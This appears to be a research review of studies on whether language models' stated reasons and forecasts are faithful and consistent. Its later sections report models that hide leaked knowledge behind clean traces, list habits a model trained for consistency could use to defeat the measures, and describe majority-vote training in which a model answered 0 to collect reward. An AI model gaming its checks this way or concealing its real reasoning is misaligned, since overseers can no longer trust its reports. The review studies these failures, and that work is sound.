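Testing whether a model's reasons change with its answer requires cases where the model gives opposite answers to the same question. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) produced such cases by giving eight models 200 factual questions, each with a source that named a plausible but wrong answer. In one condition, the user presented the source after the model had answered. In another, the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the source might contain errors. In 71 cases, all about obscure subjects, a model accepted the wrong answer in one condition and rejected it in the other.

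Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" from the reasoning and compared the rest using embeddings:

| Two pieces of reasoning by the same model | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same question, opposite answers | 0.784 |
| Same question, same answer | 0.817 |
| Different questions | 0.140 |

The reasoning behind opposite answers was therefore 96% as similar as the reasoning behind matching ones (0.784 / 0.817).

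In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to give the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese amateur astronomer, and the source called him a politician. Claude accepted this in the first condition and rejected it in the second. Both times, it wrote that Seki was an astronomer who co-discovered Comet Ikeya-Seki in 1965 and taught guitar, and it rated its confidence at 4 out of 5. The two texts had a similarity of 0.916.

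Jeripity Venkata concludes that most of the reasoning displays what the model knows about the subject, and that only a small part justifies the decision. But in the Seki example, the decisive reason did change. When Claude accepted the source, it suggested that there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician, and when it rejected the source, it wrote that the claim didn't fit what it knew. The embeddings stayed similar because biographical facts took up most of the text. The prompts also differed, and a model can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same facts when one prompt includes an instruction to distrust the document. High similarity is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning was unfaithful.

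The results for individual models are even less certain, because each model contributed only 3 to 13 of the 71 pairs. GPT-4o was the only one whose reasoning reliably changed with its answer. The similarity of its reasoning was 0.132 lower for opposite answers than for matching ones (95% interval 0.077 to 0.188). In the five GPT-4o pairs that Jeripity Venkata read, the model's reasoning included specific facts, such as a place of birth, when the user presented the source after the model's first answer. When the prompt instructed the model to rely on its own knowledge, its reasoning was that it had no specific knowledge. GPT-4o supplied only 12 of the pairs but accounts for about two thirds of the overall gap between 0.784 and 0.817. The other models' reasoning may also change with their answers, but by too little to detect in samples this small.

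For three models, Jeripity Venkata could compare the trace with the explanation shown to the user. When the answers were opposite, the average similarity was 0.709 between traces and 0.787 between explanations. Most of this difference came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Researchers should therefore compare traces as well as explanations where traces are available, because explanations may understate a change in reasoning.

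### The trace is right but the reply is wrong

Reasoning models write the trace and the reply separately, so the two can disagree. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) looked for such disagreements by giving Qwen3-32B the eight rounds of challenges used in MT-Consistency. One question asked where tonsillar tissue is commonly found. After the challenge "Are you sure?", the trace went through the options again and ended with C, the correct answer, but the reply gave D.

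The researchers measured how often this happens in three steps:

1. They took the questions that the model first answered correctly and found the first round in which its reply was wrong.
2. They gave the trace from that round to a judge, another copy of Qwen3-32B, which named the option that the trace concluded or reported that there was no clear conclusion. The judge saw neither the question nor the correct answer.
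3. They counted how often the trace had concluded the correct answer.

| Questions | Reasoning | Flip rate | Trace still correct at first flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency | On | 12.0% | 50.7% of 67 flips |
| MT-Consistency | Off | 30.1% | 12.8% of 179 flips |
| MMLU-Pro (up to ten options) | On | 17.5% | 50.0% of 40 flips |
| MMLU-Pro | Off | 37.1% | 14.6% of 82 flips |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | On | 4.3% | 32.0% of 25 flips |

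The table supports a more modest reading than Li, Krishnan and Padman's conclusion that reasoning creates the gap between trace and answer. On MT-Consistency, turning reasoning on raised flips with a correct trace from about 4 to about 6 per 100 questions (12.0% × 50.7%), while all other flips fell from about 26 to about 6. The share of flips with a correct trace rose to one half mainly because reasoning prevented most of the others. Turning reasoning off also removes the separate trace. At most, the reply then contains an explanation, which is less likely to contradict the answer beside it.

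The results for two other models fit this explanation, though both samples are small. GPT-OSS-20B writes a separate trace, which still had the correct answer in 9 of its 17 first flips on MMLU-Pro (52.9%). Gemma-4-31B wrote its reasoning inside the reply, and the correct answer was still there in 2 of 9 flips (22.2%).

The researchers expected less of this on arithmetic questions, where the answer is the last step of the calculation. After a trace that ends in "so she has 42 apples left", the reply is unlikely to give another number. With multiple-choice questions, the model has to turn its conclusion into a letter, and the user may have just suggested a different one. This explanation is plausible, but 25 flips are too few to confirm it. The 95% interval for the 32% runs from 17% to 52%, so the true rate could be the same as for the other questions.

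The labels seem sound. GPT-4o, used as a second judge, checked 100 of the traces that the first judge had matched to the correct answer. It named the same option for 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and disagreed on one.

The reason the reply goes wrong is less clear. Immediately after the trace, the correct letter was the model's most likely choice in 84% of these cases, with an average probability of 0.82. The researchers suspect that the user's suggestion influences the rest of the reply. Chance may also contribute, because sampling from these probabilities would produce a wrong letter 18% of the time.

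Making the model rewrite its reply to match the trace didn't help. On MT-Consistency, 56% of the rewrites did harm and only 13% corrected a mistake. After several challenges, the trace contains both the user's wrong option and the right one, and the rewritten reply often gives the wrong one.

The same method would work for forecasts. A judge could read the central-bank model's trace without seeing the final number and estimate what probability the trace supports. If the judge estimated about 0.40 from the trace on date 3 and the reply gave 0.55, comparing only the replies would miss the conflict.

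### Changing the reasons while the answer stays the same

Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, found the opposite pattern, in which changing the reasons has little effect on the answer. They studied systems in which one model proposes an answer with a rationale and a second model checks it. The checker received the evidence, the proposed answer and the rationale, then gave its own final answer and judged whether the evidence supported the output. They changed only the rationale, on 400 questions from three datasets, and used DeepSeek for both roles.

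| Change to the rationale | Judgment of support changed | Final answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless paraphrase | 1–4% | 0–1% |
| A key name, date or place swapped | 34–55% | 2–15% |
| Rewritten to imply a different answer | 35–51% | 9–30% |

Repeating the test with nothing changed altered 1.5% of the support judgments, so random variation can't explain the large numbers.

One reason for the pattern is that the checker could usually find the answer in the evidence without the rationale. Leaving the rationale out changed accuracy by no more than one percentage point. The other reason is that the checker was prompted to consider whether the rationale was faithful to the evidence. When the researchers had it judge only whether the evidence supported the answer, the false rationales changed 10–22% of its judgments. On one dataset, the researchers also asked about the answer and the rationale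 separately. In cases with a swapped name or date, the checker found the answer supported 90% of the time but the rationale faithful only 12% of the time. So many of the apparent changes in its judgment of the answer were correct rejections of a bad rationale.

The checker also made mistakes. Among 42 corrupted rationales that human reviewers confirmed as false, it accepted the output in 16 cases and rejected a correct answer in 13. When DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, acted as the checker, it changed its judgment of support in only 2–8% of cases, possibly because it worked out the support from the evidence and ignored the rationale.

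Zhang and Wu treat a rationale as a message from one model to another and make no claim about how the first model reasoned. Their results matter for forecasting systems that pass last week's rationale to this week's model. The new forecast could stay at 0.55 even if the old rationale contains a false claim, so researchers can't infer from a stable forecast that the model checked the rationale. The test also shows why researchers should record the answer separately from the judgment of whether the rationale supports it.

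### Are the reasons enough to explain the answer?

The studies so far changed the question, the pressure or the rationale. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, test an explanation for sufficiency by looking for other inputs that it fits equally well. Their method, self-consistent sufficiency or SCSuff, would work like this for the central-bank model:

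1. The model reads the news, gives a forecast and explains it by falling inflation and a weak job market.
2. The model sees only the explanation and writes other sets of news that could have led to it.
3. The model makes a forecast for each invented set.
4. The researchers compare these forecasts with the original.

If the invented sets all produce forecasts near 0.55, the explanation is sufficient. If the forecasts range from 0.30 to 0.80, something the explanation leaves out must have affected the original forecast.

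The model writes the alternatives itself because the result depends on which alternatives are considered. Nguyen and colleagues prove that an explanation that doesn't fully determine the output can be sufficient for one range of inputs and insufficient for another. For example, "falling inflation and a weak job market" might be enough to predict the forecast in ordinary years but not during a banking crisis.

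They found that explanations were generally insufficient, and that sufficiency was only weakly related to a model's size, accuracy or uncertainty. But a true explanation could score low just because it is short, since a two-sentence rationale can't contain everything in fifty news articles.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, did find a link with uncertainty, but they measured influence between the steps of an explanation rather than information missing from it. They estimated how much a model's answer depended on earlier reasoning steps that didn't logically support the answer. This hidden dependence was consistently greater when the model was less certain of its answer. If the same holds for forecasts, stated reasons will be least reliable on the open questions forecasters care about most.

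Explanations can be insufficient and still be informative. Mayne and colleagues asked 18 models for yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a patient has heart disease, along with explanations. Five other models then predicted what each would answer about a slightly different case, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

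gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise prediction accuracy from 75% to 80%, the gain is 0.05/0.25, or 20%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that gave the same answer, so the benefit doesn't come only from reading a plausible argument.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it swerved into the men. Someone who had read only the first explanation would have inferred a firm principle, which the second answer broke.

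### Do beliefs move with the trace?

If a trace is faithful, the model's belief should change as the trace develops step by step. This is hard to test with ordinary questions, where a model's belief may change simply because it has found a mistake. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by using multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct. An invented example is choosing a prime number from 3, 5, 7 and 11. Knowing mathematics gives the model no reason to prefer one option, so the researchers can check whether its belief stays consistent as the text continues without also measuring its ability.

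Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematical text improved consistency, but models with this training also made more logical errors. Tsujimura and colleagues infer that the consistency of a model's beliefs isn't necessarily linked to the consistency of its text. So when forecasts are compared, a judge's rating of a trace's logic can't replace a measurement of the model's probability at each step.

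### Clean traces and leaked knowledge

The most direct warning for forecasting comes from *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. Of these questions, 201 resolved before any model's training data ended, and 276 resolved after every model's training data had ended. If the instruction worked, the models would do about equally well on both sets. Human forecasters scored about the same on both, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243.

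The models did better on the older questions, even when they had to reason step by step under the instruction. GPT-4o checked their traces for logical errors and for references to later events:

| | Three reasoning models | Six other models |
|---|---|---|
| Traces without logical errors | 99.4% | 96.7% |
| Traces without later information | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| Brier score on newer questions minus score on older ones | 0.097 | 0.067 |

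The models with the cleanest traces therefore had the largest gap. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to forecast whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. In its trace, it cited the history of similar conflicts and suggested a rough starting point of 10–20%, but its forecast was 0.04. The model may have had other reasons to go lower, but there was no ceasefire, and knowing that would also have lowered its forecast.

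The size of the gap is hard to interpret because some gap would appear even without a leak. Knowledge from before 2023 is more useful for a question about 2023 than for one about 2025. Comparing two models on the same questions from late 2024 gives stronger evidence of a leak. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier, scored 0.204. Their scores were similar on questions that neither could have seen.

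The evidence that cleaner traces go with more leakage is weaker. The rates of traces without later information differ by only 0.6 percentage points, and the three reasoning models may remember more. But the study shows that a model can produce a trace with no sign of later information and still benefit from it. In the war study, Claude revealed the leak by naming Iran's new leader too soon. A more careful account would have hidden the leak and looked more consistent from date to date.

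### Can unfaithful reasons still be useful?

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, suggest treating a model's explanations as arguments to evaluate, without assuming that they describe how the model reached its conclusion. A doctor could use a model's list of evidence for and against a diagnosis this way. Lawyers and analysts are used to judging arguments without knowing what persuaded the person making them.

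Yet Herrewijnen and colleagues also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon." Both positions make sense if we separate claims about the world from claims about the model. When the central-bank model writes that hiring has slowed, an analyst can check the jobs report, and the claim's truth doesn't depend on what produced the 0.55. But if she concludes that the forecast will fall once hiring recovers, she is relying on the stated reason to predict the model's behavior.

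Some uses of consistency scores therefore survive the objection better than others:

| Use of the score | Does it require faithful reasons? |
|---|---|
| Warning a reader that today's account conflicts with last week's | No, because the reader relies on the text |
| Finding new claims that the evidence doesn't support | No |
| Finding leaked information | No if the text reveals the leak, but a clean text doesn't rule one out |
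| Predicting which news will change the forecast | Yes, or a separate test of the model's behavior |
| Showing that the model's judgment is steady | Yes |

For the last two uses, researchers can test the stated reason by changing the evidence behind it. They could give the central-bank model its date 2 evidence again, replacing only the weak jobs report with a strong one. If the weak job market supported the forecast of 0.55, the new forecast should be lower. If the average forecast over repeated runs fell to 0.42 after the strong report but stayed at 0.55 after an irrelevant edit, the jobs report must have affected the forecast. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) notes that tests of this kind show what an output depends on but not how the model computes it. An analyst who only wants to know how the forecast will respond to the next jobs report doesn't need to see that computation.

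## Are consistent models more accurate?

Inconsistency always indicates some error, but consistency guarantees very little about accuracy. For example, an analyst who knows how a forecast will change after the next jobs report still doesn't know whether the forecast is accurate.

### What a contradiction proves

Contradictory forecasts can't all be right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup at 50%. To be consistent, the model must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives less, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, though we can't tell which from the numbers alone.

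The same holds for one question asked repeatedly without news, and here the cost of inconsistency can be calculated exactly. If the replies scatter around an average of p̄, then

average of (pᵢ − o)² = (p̄ − o)² + variance of the pᵢ

Suppose the central-bank model answers 0.45 one day and 0.65 the next, with no news in between. If the bank cuts, the two squared errors average 0.2125, whereas answering 0.55 both times would have scored 0.2025. The difference of 0.01 is the variance of the two answers, and it is the same if the bank doesn't cut. Random variation with a standard deviation of 0.10, the average for repeated replies in the experiment described earlier, therefore makes the Brier score 0.01 worse. Memory improved the score in ForecastGym by the same amount, so it may have helped there just by reducing random variation.

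A model can be consistent without being accurate. A model that answers 0.5 to every question on every date never drifts, but its Brier score is 0.25, where 0 is perfect. A model that steadily gives 0.9 to events that never happen scores 0.81.

An excellent system can also be inconsistent. Leela Chess Zero plays chess better than any human. Fluri and colleagues rotated and mirrored 200,000 positions without pawns, which doesn't change who is winning. On a scale from −1 to 1, the program's evaluation changed by more than 0.25 for 0.6% of them. Letting the program search eight times as many positions reduced the number of inconsistencies by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The extra search improved both play and consistency, so the result doesn't show that one causes the other.

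### Ten rules for related forecasts

Paleka and colleagues measure inconsistency as the risk-free profit a trader could make from it. Suppose the central-bank model gives a probability of 0.55 to a cut by September and 0.60 to no cut, which adds up to 1.15. These probabilities are treated as prices, and a trader can move each one to a new value. If the trader moves the price of an event from p to p′ and the event happens, the trader earns log p′ − log p. If it doesn't happen, the trader earns log(1 − p′) − log(1 − p).

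The trader's best choice here is to move the two prices to about 0.474 and 0.526, which add up to 1:

- If the bank cuts, the trader loses 0.148 on the first price and gains 0.171 on the second.
- If it doesn't, the trader gains 0.155 on the first and loses 0.132 on the second.

The profit is about 0.023 either way, which is the model's inconsistency score. A check fails if the score is at least 0.01, the score for forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60. The same gap scores higher when a forecast is near 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also have a sum that is 0.10 away from 1, but they score about 0.057, because moving from 1% to 11% changes the odds much more than moving from 50% to 60%.

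The researchers applied this measure to ten rules and compared the scores with accuracy. They used eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, with and without step-by-step reasoning. One set of questions came from forecasting sites, and a language model wrote the other from news articles. In the table, A and B are any two events. A positive correlation means that forecasters that broke the rule more tended to have worse Brier scores.

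| Rule | What must hold | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A and "not A" add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | The same question in other words gets the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, B is at least as probable as A | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | "A and B" is no more probable than either, and at least A plus B minus 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
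| Or | "A or B" is at least as probable as either, and at most A plus B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | A times "B if A" equals "A and B" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | A equals the weighted average of "A if B" and "A if not B" | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

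The two conditional rules are the only ones with strong correlations on both sets. They also did well on a second measure, the number of standard deviations between the forecasts and those of a consistent forecaster with random sampling error. One reason may be that these rules are hard to satisfy by accident. A model that always answers 0.5 passes seven of the ten rules. It fails the two conditional rules and the "but" rule, for example because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

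The expected-evidence rule is the most relevant to updating because it applies the martingale property to one possible piece of news. Its correlation with accuracy was close to zero in both columns, but on the second measure it was 0.77 for one set of questions and 0.06 for the other. These results provide little support for the idea that a model that plans its updates coherently also forecasts well.

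Another reason not to rely on the exact figures is that there were only a dozen forecasters. With so few, a correlation of 0.49 has a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 0.8, although one of 0.92 would still be clearly positive. General ability also explains part of the pattern. The error rate on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score on the same two sets, only a little lower than those for the combined consistency score. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may simply be better at both forecasting and consistency.

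Random variation also adds to the failures. The reasoning model o1-mini failed 56% of the paraphrase checks on questions from forecasting sites. For forecasts near 0.5, a gap of 0.10 is enough to fail. If a model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.10, two answers to the same question will differ by more than 0.10 48% of the time. Many of o1-mini's failures may therefore have had nothing to do with the wording.

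All these models are about two years old. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found that models with good forecasts overall didn't necessarily revise them consistently, which suggests a looser connection.

### Choosing a model or trusting a forecast

These correlations compare forecasters' averages over many questions. They can help someone choose between two models before any outcomes are known. They don't show whether the central-bank model's forecast this week is less reliable because it conflicts with one of the model's other forecasts. Finding that out requires comparing how accurate a single model is on questions where its forecasts conflict and on questions where they don't.

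The link between consistency and accuracy will usually look much weaker on single questions than across many, because luck has a large effect on any single outcome. If an event has a 90% chance of happening, a forecast of 0.9 gets a Brier score (squared error) of 0.01 when it happens and 0.81 when it doesn't. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored the written reasons that human forecasters gave in a tournament. The score had a correlation of 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a whole season, but only 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast. It therefore accounts for about 26% of the variation in accuracy among forecasters and under 4% among single forecasts.

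### Does making forecasts consistent improve them?

If inconsistency causes errors, removing it should improve accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested this with a program called ArbitrageForecaster. For each question, it writes a related question, gets GPT-4o-mini's forecasts for both, adjusts them to the consistent prices the trader would choose, and returns the adjusted forecast for the original question. It can repeat this process on its own adjusted forecasts up to four times.

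The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the rules used to adjust them. The improvement was largest for negation, smaller for paraphrase and smallest for expected evidence. But the forecasts did not reliably become more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

Some simple algebra helps explain why. Take the negation rule again, with forecasts of p for a cut and q for no cut. Moving both by the same amount until they add up to 1 always reduces the sum of their squared errors, whatever the bank does, by

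(p + q − 1)² / 2

Adjusting forecasts of 0.55 and 0.60 to 0.475 and 0.525 reduces the total squared error by 0.011, or less than 0.006 per question, which is a small gain for a fairly large contradiction. The gain also applies only to the pair's total. If the bank cuts, the squared error for "no cut" falls from 0.36 to 0.276, but the squared error for "cut" rises from 0.2025 to 0.276. A user who asked only about a cut would have been better off with the inconsistent forecast. ArbitrageForecaster uses a logarithmic score, so its numbers differ slightly, but it also returns only one forecast from each set, and the guarantee doesn't cover that forecast.

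This kind of adjustment also adds no information about the world. If GPT-4o-mini is wrong about the economy, both of its forecasts will reflect the mistake, and making them agree won't correct it.

### Entrenchment and accuracy

He et al. compared their Martingale Score, which measures whether a model tends to move further toward what it already believed, with the Brier score. Each data point was a combination of a model, a prompt and a reasoning method, tested on more than 100 questions. They used the absolute value of the Martingale Score, so a tendency to retreat toward the middle counted as much as one to become entrenched.

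Martingale Scores further from zero were associated with worse accuracy. When models reasoned step by step about forecasting questions, a Martingale Score of 0 corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and one of 0.04 to a Brier score worse than 0.25. The association remained in regressions that controlled for the model, the prompt, the type of question and the reasoning method, so it can't be explained just by one model being both more entrenched and less accurate than the rest.

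He et al. also write that they demonstrated causality, but their evidence doesn't establish it. They varied the prompts, but a prompt that tells a model to argue only for its existing belief could reduce accuracy in other ways, such as by making the first answer more extreme, and they didn't control for how extreme the forecasts were.

This omission matters because the models were barely better than guessing. If an event is equally likely to happen or not, an uninformative forecast of p has an expected Brier score of 0.25 + (p − 0.5)². Moving the forecast from 0.6 to 0.7 then worsens the expected score from 0.26 to 0.29. A weak forecaster therefore loses accuracy whenever it becomes more confident. The association might weaken or reverse for a strong model whose first answers are too cautious, because thinking longer should move its forecasts away from 0.5.

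The paper is also inconsistent about its evidence on paper reviews. The results section reports that entrenchment was correlated with lower accuracy in both paper reviews and forecasting, but the limitations section states that the study does not demonstrate this correlation for paper reviews, and suggests that acceptance decisions are too noisy. It is safer to treat the correlation as a finding about forecasting questions only.

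### People who update often and in small steps

Atanasov and colleagues found in 2020 that more accurate human forecasters tend to update more often and by smaller amounts, according to Karvetski and colleagues. Karvetski's team found a similar pattern in a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Among 990 forecaster records from the last three seasons, accuracy had a correlation of 0.57 with smaller average updates and 0.52 with the number of forecasts per question. The best predictor was accuracy in the previous season, with a correlation of 0.70.

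Part of this may come from how the researchers measured accuracy. They multiplied each person's score by the share of questions they answered, which favored people who answered more questions. The tournament score also covered every day a question was open, so frequent updaters benefited from reacting to news sooner.

Mathematically, a forecaster who checks the news often should also be expected to make small updates. A correct forecaster who starts at 0.5 has an expected total squared movement of 0.25 by the time the question resolves. If that total is spread over four equal changes, each step is 0.25, and if it is spread over 25, each step is 0.10. Small steps may therefore result from following the news closely, and a forecaster who made smaller updates without checking more often would not necessarily become more accurate.

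This limits what the human finding implies for language models. In a replay, the researcher chooses the dates, so the number of updates doesn't measure the model's diligence. A model can also have the smallest possible updates by never changing its forecast.

### What readers like in a rationale

Karvetski and colleagues used forecasts from the same tournament to find which kinds of written reasoning go with accuracy. They had GPT-4o rate the rationales for 55,463 forecasts, scoring each from 0 to 2 on sixty patterns, such as whether it used statistics or showed confirmation bias. They then used a regression to combine the ratings into one score.

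One of the patterns, a rationale that fits its forecast, is close to narrative coherence within a single account. It had the largest positive weight in the regression, both for single forecasts and for forecasters. But nearly every rationale showed it, so it is most useful for finding the few that don't. The largest negative weight was for extreme confidence in single forecasts and for oversimplification in forecasters.

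The combined score was also much better at finding bad forecasts than good ones. When the researchers sorted forecasts into nine equal groups by score, those in the lowest group had Brier scores that were on average 0.13 worse than the crowd's. In the third-lowest group the gap was 0.04, and it changed little across the higher groups.

In the last season, other forecasters had rated 5,190 of the rationales for usefulness. The researchers repeated the comparison with questions that resolved in 2025, where readers rated how helpful they found each rationale:

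| Measure | Questions | Correlation with accuracy of single forecasts | Correlation with accuracy of forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's ratings, combined | Tournament | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Readers' ratings | Tournament | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o's ratings, combined | 2025 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Readers' ratings | 2025 | 0.19 | 0.33 |

The tournament readers tended to give longer rationales higher ratings. The square root of a rationale's word count had a correlation of 0.62 with their ratings and −0.03 with accuracy. They also gave high ratings to rationales full of facts and barely marked down extreme confidence. They often disagreed with one another, and the average correlation between two readers' ratings was 0.33.

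However, the first two rows of the table don't compare GPT-4o and the tournament readers on equal terms. GPT-4o was given both the forecast and the rationale, while the readers were given only the rationale. GPT-4o may also have memorized the outcomes of events between 2011 and 2015. On the 2025 questions, which resolved after the model's training data ended, the readers did slightly better than GPT-4o on single forecasts.

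Readers may find it even harder to judge a forecast from a language model's rationale than from a human's. They can recognize many weak human forecasters by their short guesses or appeals to gut feeling. But a language model can write a long, factual rationale for any forecast, so the features that impress readers are present whether the forecast is good or bad.

### When a judge rates the reasoning

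Some researchers report a closer link between good reasoning and accuracy in language models. Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues (2026) built STRIDE, a system that forecasts series of numbers, such as electricity use, and writes reasons for its forecasts. A judge model rated the reasons from 1 to 5 on knowledge of the subject, correct identification of trends, relevant events, and fit with the predicted numbers. STRIDE had higher ratings and lower errors than four general-purpose models, and they conclude that better reasoning "consistently yields" lower error.

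The judge's instructions undermine this conclusion because they include the values that actually occurred and an ideal analysis for comparison. The rating for identifying trends correctly is therefore partly a measure of accuracy, so higher ratings should go with lower error.

The fourth rating, whether the reasons fit the numbers, is the closest to consistency and depends least on the outcome. The paper's detailed results allow a comparison of this rating with accuracy across five general-purpose models. The table gives the average rating and average error for two groups of five datasets. Error is relative to that of a simple baseline forecast, and lower is better.

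| Model | Fit, first group | Error, first group | Fit, second group | Error, second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.90 | 0.85 | 4.52 | 1.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.37 | 1.26 | 4.05 | 1.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.37 | 1.10 | 4.06 | 1.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.21 | 1.46 | 3.57 | 1.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.84 | 1.73 | 2.87 | 1.58 |

In the first group, the correlation between fit and error is −0.96, so models whose reasons fit their numbers were much more accurate. In the second group it is 0.05, which is almost no relation. The first result also depends heavily on one dataset on which both Claude models did very badly, and without that dataset the correlation is about −0.56. Five models are too few to settle the question, but these results don't support the claim of a consistent link.

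STRIDE shows that reasons can fit a forecast without being right. On data about Amazon and Apple, its reasons scored 4.95 and 4.91 for fitting the forecast but 1.79 and 1.62 for identifying trends. On the Apple data, its forecast error was slightly higher than that of Chronos-2.0, the purely numerical model it is built on. A close fit also doesn't mean that the forecast is based on the written reasons. The numerical part of STRIDE uses the language model's internal state after that model has read the data and a draft analysis, and the language model writes the final reasons separately.

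Ahamed and colleagues have better evidence that the content of the reasoning matters. When they trained the system with reasons that belonged to other series, its error on weekly solar-power data was 0.985, compared with 0.315 with the matching reasons. The mismatched reasons were as well written as the originals, so the benefit of the originals must have come from their content about the particular series.

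### How a coherent story can mislead

Adding detail to an account can make it more convincing but less likely to be true. Suppose the central-bank model writes that unemployment will rise over the summer, that this will bring inflation down, and that the bank will then cut by September. Each step sounds likely, but if the first has a probability of 0.7, the second 0.6 given the first, and the third 0.9 given both, the whole story has a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 0.38. The probability that the bank cuts by September for any reason must be at least as high, since this story is only one way it could happen.

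Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when someone judges the detailed story to be more probable than the bare event. The "and" rule tests for the same mistake, and o1-mini broke it in about a quarter of the checks, though random variation may account for some of the violations. Hastie and Pennington found with jurors that completeness is one of the qualities that make a story seem coherent. A measure of narrative coherence that rewards completeness may therefore give a higher score to the account with more guesses. Details that are already known, such as a published jobs report, add evidence rather than guesses.

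Details can also distort beliefs when they are true but irrelevant. Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fooling Yourself* with 379 people, divided among three versions of a task. In the main version, 128 people had to work out which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts. They received clues over ten rounds, gave a probability each time, and earned more for accurate answers. Each clue had a 45% chance of naming the guilty suspect and a 30% chance of naming the innocent one. The other 25% of clues were uninformative because they named neither suspect, whoever was guilty, and participants knew this. Such a clue might be that an artist had sketched both suspects and the portraits looked alike.

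Each clue that names a suspect multiplies the odds of that suspect's guilt by 1.5. After three such clues, the right probability is about 0.77, and an uninformative clue should leave it there. Yet many participants went back to exactly 0.5, as if they had forgotten the earlier evidence. The researchers compared this with two other versions of the task:

| Version | Changed their answer after an uninformative round | Average change | Participants who fit a "back to 0.5" rule |
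|---|---|---|---|
| Story with irrelevant clues | 76.3% | 0.142 | 36.7% |
| Coloured balls drawn from an urn | 63.6% | 0.103 | 21.6% |
| Same story, with a message that there was no new information | 61.7% | 0.051 | 8.9% |

The third row shows that the story alone was not the problem, because people rarely went back to 0.5 when a message told them plainly that nothing new had arrived. The irrelevant clues made people less sure of what they had already learned, but didn't persuade them that the other suspect was guilty. Later answers suggest that many continued from 0.5 instead of returning to their earlier view. Someone who reads a model's weekly reports could be affected in the same way if each report adds a new but irrelevant detail, even if the model's forecast stays the same.

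These resets are a form of drift. To estimate how much they reduce accuracy, Albertazzi and colleagues simulated people who update perfectly except that they reset to 0.5 as often as the participants did. With irrelevant clues, the typical simulated person needed 74 rounds to become 95% sure of either suspect, compared with 42 with a message that there was no new information. Over 100 rounds, their Brier score was 0.088 worse than that of someone who never reset, compared with 0.008 with the message. The simulated groups differed only in how often they reset, so the drift caused the loss of accuracy.

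## What happens when models are trained or prompted to be consistent?

Consistency measures work best on models that nobody has trained to score well on them. If developers reward a model for consistency, training strengthens whatever raises the score, including habits that have nothing to do with good judgment. The central-bank model could pick up any of these:

| Habit | Measures it defeats | What exposes it |
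|---|---|---|
| Never changing the forecast | Flip counts, the Martingale Score, the movement test | Evidence that should change the forecast |
| Hedging near 0.5 | Seven of the ten rules for related forecasts | The Brier score |
| Repeating the last rationale | Overlap of reasons, embedding similarity | Whether the model revised the reasons that new evidence affects |
| Writing vaguely | Searches for contradictions | Whether the rationale helps a reader predict the model's other answers |

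A rationale such as "the outlook is uncertain and depends on incoming data" fits a weak jobs report as well as a strong one, so later rationales are unlikely to contradict it.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Researchers have seen this kind of failure in models trained by majority vote on science and mathematics questions. The model answers a question many times, a program treats the most common answer as correct, and every reply that matches it earns a reward. The method is attractive because nobody has to supply the right answers.

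*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, after 846 steps of such training. On a problem about preparing a sugar solution, the model calculated the correct mass, 68.4 grams, in its reasoning but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a problem about a spinning wheel. Both answers earned the full reward because all the model's other answers were 0 too.

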